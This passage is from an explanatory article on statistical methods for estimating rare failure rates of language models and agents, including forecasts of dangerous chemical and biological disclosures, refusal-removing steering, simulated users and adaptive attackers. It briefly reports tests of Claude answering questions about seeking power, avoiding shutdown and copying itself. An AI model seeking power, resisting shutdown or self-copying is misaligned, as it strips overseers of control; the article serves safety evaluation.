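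OpenAI says its method of forecasting from replayed conversations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, and would be absent from about 37% of such samples.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the other responses came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to forecast failures in a large deployment from a few hundred queries, even if none of those queries produced a failure. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

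They start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query (q(c) in the first section's sum over contexts). The model may refuse two queries in testing, even though one would elicit the behaviour once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. The highest elicitation probability in a set tends to rise as the set grows, just as the tallest person in a large crowd tends to be taller than the tallest in a small one.

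To forecast this rise, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

score that one query in n exceeds = A + B × log n

They fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻²·²⁵ (0.56%) and one in 100,000 has one above about 2.1%.

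The main experiments concerned information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. They tested four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows both methods' average errors, converted into factors.

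| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 47× | 235× |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6× | 4,500× |
| Chance that at least one response contains the target text | 19× | 330× |

The errors averaged in the first row varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Increasing the number of test queries to 1,000 reduced the average error to between 16× and 29×, depending on the size of the larger set. Forecasts from the line were too low in 34% of cases and those from the bell curve in 72%, and forecasts that are too low give false reassurance.

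Most of these figures are for the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which researchers can compute from the model without sampling any answers, but real instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, although the probabilities were also much higher, which leaves less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

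The same study also tested misaligned actions by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under system prompts that gave it various jobs and personalities. Where no prompt in the test set had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecast. That is a small improvement, and multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

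### More queries of the same kind

A language model generated all the queries. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 of them from a single set of instructions, and the ordinary version wrote the system prompts and the multiple-choice questions. Each experiment used another part of the same collection as its "deployment." Jones and colleagues showed that a small sample can often predict the extremes of a larger sample from the same source. They did not compare any forecast with live traffic, and they say they did not study what happens when real queries differ from the test queries or attackers adapt.

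In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts from real people. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response to each would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. They had divided the prompts at random, so a change in what users ask for can't explain the error.

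They give two explanations. The scores may not follow a straight line, and if the highest scores rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low. Or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt. A kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000 will be absent from about 90% of test sets of 1,000 prompts, but a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about ten examples. If these ten have little in common with the more common prompts, no formula fitted to the common ones can predict how the model will respond to them.

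Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures become predictable. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with traps, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, where they changed the model as little as possible, the error for one small model typically fell by a factor of about three.

### Oversampling risky contexts

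A tester can also make failures more common in the test and then correct for having done so. With p(c) and s(c) again standing for a context's share of real use and of the test, and fᵢ equal to 1 when test conversation i fails and 0 otherwise,

estimated rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [p(cᵢ) ÷ s(cᵢ)] × fᵢ

Importance weighting counts a failure for less when contexts like the one it occurred in are more common in the test than in deployment, and for more when they are rarer. In the simplest version, stratified sampling, the tester sorts contexts into groups, measures the failure rate in each, weights each rate by the group's share of real traffic, and adds up the results.

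Suppose risky contexts are 1% of traffic and the agent fails in 0.5% of them, while it fails in 0.001% of the rest. The true failure rate is

0.01 × 0.5% + 0.99 × 0.001% ≈ 0.006%

A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about six failures. If the tester instead made half the sample risky conversations, the sample would contain about 250 failures, and the raw failure rate would be 0.25%, about 42 times the true rate. Weighting the failure rates of risky and other conversations by their shares in deployment gives the true rate of 0.006%.

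The corrected estimate is also more precise. Its standard error is about 24% of the true rate, compared with 41% for the random sample, which would need about three times as many conversations to match it. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary contexts, where the test will probably find at most one failure, and any failure counts 99 times as much as one in a risky context. A test with 18% risky contexts would reduce the standard error to about 20%, but it would find fewer failures.

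Oversampling saves the most work when a few contexts cause most of the failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found this pattern in school maths problems with varying names and numbers, where a small set of versions made models fail repeatedly.

The correction depends on knowing the shares. If risky contexts are actually 2% of traffic, the true rate is about 0.011%, and the corrected estimate of 0.006% is too low by a factor of 1.8. A company with logs can measure this share fairly easily, because 10,000 random conversations would contain about 100 risky ones, but an outsider usually has to guess. For prompt injections, the share is how often the agent encounters them, which is very uncertain.

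As with WildChat, weighting can't add contexts that the test lacks. Suppose one deployment conversation in 10,000 is of a kind missing from the test, and the agent fails in half of those conversations. They add 0.005 percentage points to the true failure rate, nearly doubling it, but the estimate stays at 0.006%.

Generated conversations in the risky group also have to resemble real risky conversations. If a model writes harder ones, in which the agent fails 2% of the time instead of 0.5%, the corrected estimate will be 0.021%, or 3.5 times too high, even if each group's share of real conversations is known exactly. False alarms from the grader in the ordinary group would raise the estimate further, because that group has most of the weight.

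Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling with a correction as a way for future versions of their method to estimate very rare failures.

### Reweighting when the inputs have a formula

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance weighting in a setting where they could measure the true probabilities. They used three tiny language models and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random strings of English words, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have missed the selected token.

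Two methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely and reweighted the results. Both were more accurate than two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. But Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the known true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises this step, which a tester who doesn't know the true failure rate couldn't carry out. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how accurate they would be in practice.

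Wu and Hilton could calculate p(c) exactly because they defined the inputs themselves, but nobody has a formula for the probability that a customer will write a given message. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by defining their own distribution of prompts. Their program turns random numbers into strings of tokens and searches in stages for prompts that make a model write excessively long answers. If one prompt in ten passes the first length threshold, and one in ten of the prompts that pass each threshold also passes the next, the probability of passing four thresholds is one in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 model runs and works on closed models such as GPT-5.4. The researchers caution that the results are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment, since real users don't write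 random strings.

### Rare outputs from an ordinary query

A model can answer the same query safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

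| Model | One answer (most likely wording) | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to grader errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of entirely safe requests as having produced harm. The grader used here can't have been that inaccurate on Olmo-3-7B's answers, or the last figure would be higher, but false alarms may explain some of the increase.

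To avoid sampling 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model. They add a vector to its internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse, sample from this copy, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy

If the copy writes a certain harmful answer 1% of the time and the original writes it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence in the copy's conversations counts as a thousandth of a failure. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate both of these probabilities exactly, unlike the probability of a customer's message.

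The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions, and the reduction in samples was largest where these were rare.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. 10,000 samples are too few to check the lower figure, but the gap is far larger than any plausible error. A precise failure rate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate among users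 who ask the same thing in their own words.

They then used the estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This is an easy test, because a random split puts versions of the same request in both sets and the second set is only 2.3 times as large as the first. Like Jones and colleagues, they did not use live traffic.

Reweighting also fails when the unsafe copy misbehaves in different ways from the original. Suppose the original has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 100,000. The copy gives the first kind 10% of the time but the second only as often as the original does. In 1,000 samples, the second kind will almost certainly be absent, and the estimate will be half the true rate. In about one test in 100, the second kind will appear, count as a full failure, and make the estimate about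 50 times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, even though nearly every one is wrong. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) guards against this by making a second estimate from the same samples, which extrapolates from how the failure rate changes as the unsafe behaviour is turned up. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning that reweighting may have failed.

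This mismatch appears to be common. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion answers from a small model to see what its rare outputs look like, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. They compared these with outputs from models altered to produce the same behaviour more often. None of the methods they tested, including the one that Angell and colleagues use, both needed little compute and faithfully reproduced the original model's rare outputs. The most faithful method was to train the model on its own rare outputs, but this requires first finding them through ordinary sampling.

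Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason first. They suggest extending the method to longer conversations with a user simulator, which would add the simulator's errors. The weights would also multiply across turns. If the original and the unsafe copy differed by a factor of ten in each of five turns, a conversation's weight could be as small as one in 100,000, and a few conversations with much larger weights would determine the estimate.

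## Correcting a simulated estimate with a small human sample

The studies of τ-bench with human customers found that agents failed at different rates with people than with simulated customers, and the size of the gap depended on the simulator. A developer who can collect some human runs can measure the gap and correct for it. People and the simulator each play the customer on the same small set of tasks. The developer subtracts the agent's failure rate with the simulator from its failure rate with people, then adds the difference to the failure rate from a much larger set of simulated runs.

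This correction applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They designed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many easily obtained predictions from a machine-learning model. Here the predictions are the results of simulated runs, and the measurements are the results of human ones.

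### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose that only the simulator does N of the tasks, while people and the simulator both do another n. Then

corrected rate = simulated rate on the N tasks + (human rate on the n tasks − simulated rate on the n tasks)

standard error = √(V_sim ÷ N + V_diff ÷ n)

V_sim is the variance of the simulated results, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. V_diff is the variance of the difference between the human and simulated results on the same task. Because N is usually much larger than n, the second term accounts for most of the error.

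The method assumes that both sets of tasks are random samples from the same pool and that nobody used the n human results to build or tune the simulator. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate. If its failures were decided by coin toss, the corrected rate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be large.

In that case the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, λ, for how useful the simulator is:

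corrected rate = human rate on the n tasks + λ × (simulated rate on the N tasks − simulated rate on the n tasks)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it is the human rate alone. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. The most precise estimate comes from

λ = covariance of human and simulated results ÷ [(1 + n ÷ N) × V_sim]

With this weight and a reasonably large sample, the method is essentially never less precise than using the human runs alone.

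The human runs alone already give an unbiased rate. In the second version of the formula, the simulated runs only indicate whether the tasks that people happened to get were harder or easier than the rest of the pool.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent fails with a simulated user on 22% of 1,000 tasks. On 100 other tasks from the same pool, it fails 21 times with the simulated user and 35 times with people. The table shows how the results on the 100 tasks overlap.

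| | Fails with simulated user | Succeeds with simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with people | 17 | 18 |
| Succeeds with people | 4 | 61 |

The corrected failure rate is 22% + (35% − 21%) = 36%. The simulated rate of 22% has a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points, but by this estimate it is 14 points too low.

The corrected rate has a standard error of 4.7 points. The 100 human runs alone give 35% with a standard error of 4.8 points, so the 1,000 simulated runs add almost no precision. The simulated and human runs disagree on 22 of the 100 tasks, so the difference between them varies almost as much from task to task as the human results do.

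The best weight is about 0.53. It gives a corrected rate of 35.5% and lowers the standard error to 4.2 points. The developer would have needed about 129 human runs to get the same precision without a simulator, so the 1,000 simulated runs add as much precision as about 29 more human runs. Even a million simulated runs would add only as much as about 33.

The gain depends on how often the agent fails the same task with both people and the simulator. The next table keeps the totals at 35 and 21 failures and changes only this overlap.

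| Failures in common | Standard error, unweighted | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (about what chance would give) | 6.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 17 | 4.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 21 (the most possible) | 3.7 points | 3.5 points |

All three simulators have the same average failure rate, so they would look equally good if compared by their averages. With the first simulator, the unweighted correction is clearly worse than using the human runs alone.

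Even a good simulator's results can correlate weakly with human results, because two people given the same task often get different results. Suppose half of the variance in human results comes from differences between tasks, and the rest from chance and differences between people. A simulator that perfectly imitated a random person, run once per task, would then have a correlation of only 0.5 with the human results. Averaging many runs of each task would raise the correlation to about 0.7 and double the reduction in the number of human runs needed. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which examines simulated participants in experiments, also recommends averaging several model responses for each participant.

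Adding more simulated users has limited value without correcting the estimate with human data. *SimGym* (2026) used simulated shoppers to predict whether changes to 50 online shops would make real shoppers add items to their baskets more or less often. The predicted direction was right in 67% of cases with 50 simulated shoppers per shop and 73% with 300. Increasing the number to 700 improved accuracy little further.

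### How many human runs a test needs

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for planning. When simulated runs are plentiful, they reduce the number of human runs needed by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation between human and simulated results. In the invented example, the correlation is about 0.5, so the reduction is about a quarter. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the number by about half.

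Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between the agent's failure rate and a fixed target, at the 5% significance level. With the variances from the example, the developer would need about 715 human runs without a simulator, 605 with 1,000 simulated runs and 550 with 10,000, according to Chen and colleagues' formula. Adding more simulated runs can't reduce the number below about 540. A pilot with 100 paired runs is useful for estimating the correlation, but detecting a difference this small still requires several hundred human runs.

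Rare failures require far more human runs. If the agent fails with 1% of people, 100 human runs will contain no failures 37% of the time. If the simulated runs of the same 100 tasks also contain none, the estimated difference and its variance are both zero, so the unweighted formula returns the simulated rate unchanged, with a very small standard error. The simulated rate then appears to be confirmed, but by the rule of three from the previous section, the human failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

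### Results from surveys, translation and robots

Researchers have tested such corrections on several kinds of simulated or automatic results. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had language models stand in for particular people and answer survey questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Averages from the simulated answers alone were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced the answers. A weighted correction based on 100 people's answers reduced the error to about 3% to 5%.

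Most of that improvement came from the 100 people. The fitted weights on the simulated answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 across the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the human averages. Adding the simulated answers made the estimates as precise as if 101 to 107 people had answered on average, and 114 in the best case. Without the weights, adding them reduced the precision to that of 57 to 68 people.

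Giving the simulator more information about each person doesn't remove the need for a correction. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the participants in two experiments of 600 people each, on how the wording of a choice affects organ donation and the use of green energy. Although the model received a profile of about 127,000 characters for each person, estimates of the effect based only on the simulated participants were substantially biased.

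The gains can be larger when simulated results follow real ones more closely. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paired trials of a real robot with simulated trials that used the same objects and starting positions. The correction reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%, similar to the reduction in the invented example. In another case they describe, the simulation differed so much from reality that it brought no benefit.

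The same method can correct a grader instead of a user simulator. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems using 20 to 200 human ratings and 800 automatic scores. With a language-model grader's scores alone, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. But with few human ratings, the standard significance test could give false positives too often, so they recommend a permutation test for such small samples.

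Using a grader that is no better than the model it grades also limits how much human labeling a correction can save. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that if the two are equally accurate, a correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

These results support using the method for agents, but none of the studies measured how often an agent fails with its users. A customer-service simulator might save 5% of human runs or 25%, depending on how closely its results correlate with people's on the same tasks, and a developer would have to measure that correlation. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that applies the method to evaluating generative AI and specialises in estimating averages such as failure rates.

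### Choosing the tasks that people repeat

The tasks people do must represent the pool. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues recommend covering every domain and including both easier and harder tasks. If the developer selects a higher proportion of hard tasks than the pool has, the correction has to weight each difficulty group by its share of the pool.

Seshadri and colleagues gave people 18 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was only about five points lower with American participants than with the simulator, partly because the set had a large share of the hardest tasks, on which the agent did better with people. A five-point correction could therefore easily be too small for the full benchmark.

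If the developer chooses later tasks in response to earlier results, the analysis should also account for that. Most research on these corrections assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer methods can handle plans that do. If a tester keeps adding tasks of the kind that just produced a surprising failure, the ordinary formula will overstate the failure rate.

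The developer can also use some of the human data to improve the simulator. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting its estimates, and the error was smallest with 200 for training and 800 for the correction. The developer can't use the same answers for both, because the simulator would match the people it was trained on better than it matches other people, so the correction would be too small.

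### A different population

The correction replaces the simulator's bias with the human sample's bias. If 35% of tasks fail with paid participants because they misread their instructions, but only 28% would fail with real customers, the corrected rate will settle near 35% however many participants the developer recruits. The simulated and human runs also use the same mock database and grader, so errors from either don't show up in the difference between the runs.

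A correction that is right for one group of users can be wrong for another. If Seshadri and colleagues had recruited only speakers of Standard American English, their simulator would have seemed to need almost no correction, and the estimate would have stayed about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

A single correction estimated from a sample of everyone can still be wrong for separate groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to simulated answers about diet, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A developer who wants a failure rate for each group needs to sample enough people from each one to estimate a separate correction for it.

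### A new agent

The formula needs human results for the agent being evaluated, so its statistical guarantee doesn't cover measuring the gap between simulated and human results once and reusing it for every later version of the agent. Such reuse would save developers the most. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar habit in social science, where researchers check simulated participants against people in one setting and then treat the two as interchangeable in a related one.

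Suppose a new version of the agent in the invented example fails on 12% of tasks with the simulated user. Adding the old gap of 14 points gives a failure rate of 26%, while multiplying by the old ratio of 36 to 22 gives about 20%. The old data can't show which is right, and it would take several hundred new human runs to tell them apart reliably. Both could be too low if the developers used the simulator to find the faults they fixed, because they would then have removed more of the failures that it reveals than of those that only people trigger.

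The simulator may also treat the two agents differently. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three earlier sets of quality measures they tested detected the bias. They also tested a problem with user profiles built from old conversations. If a profile records a user's dissatisfaction with the old agent as a personality trait, the simulated user will keep criticising a new agent that does everything right.

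*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* gives two conditions under which a correction can carry over to a new setting. They come from medical trials that measure one thing as a substitute for another, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Surrogacy would mean here that once the simulated result is known, the version of the agent that produced it gives no further information about the human result. Comparability means that simulated and human results have the same relationship in the old sample as in the new setting. The paper provides a test that can show surrogacy to be false, and concludes that the conditions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful.

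*SYN-DIGITS* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which people have answered some survey questions but not the new one. It uses the relationship between human and simulated answers to the old questions to correct the simulated answers to the new one. This is reasonable when the new question resembles the old ones, but nobody can check whether the correction worked without human answers to the new question.

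### Attackers who adapt

Attackers break these conditions deliberately. After CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a developer could have corrected for new attacks by adding 70 percentage points to the success rate of the strongest existing one. But that correction applied to one model and the attacks people had found by then. Once the developer blocks those attacks, the correction is too large for attackers who repeat them and may be too small for attackers who find better ones. To update it, the developer has to pay people to attack the new defence.
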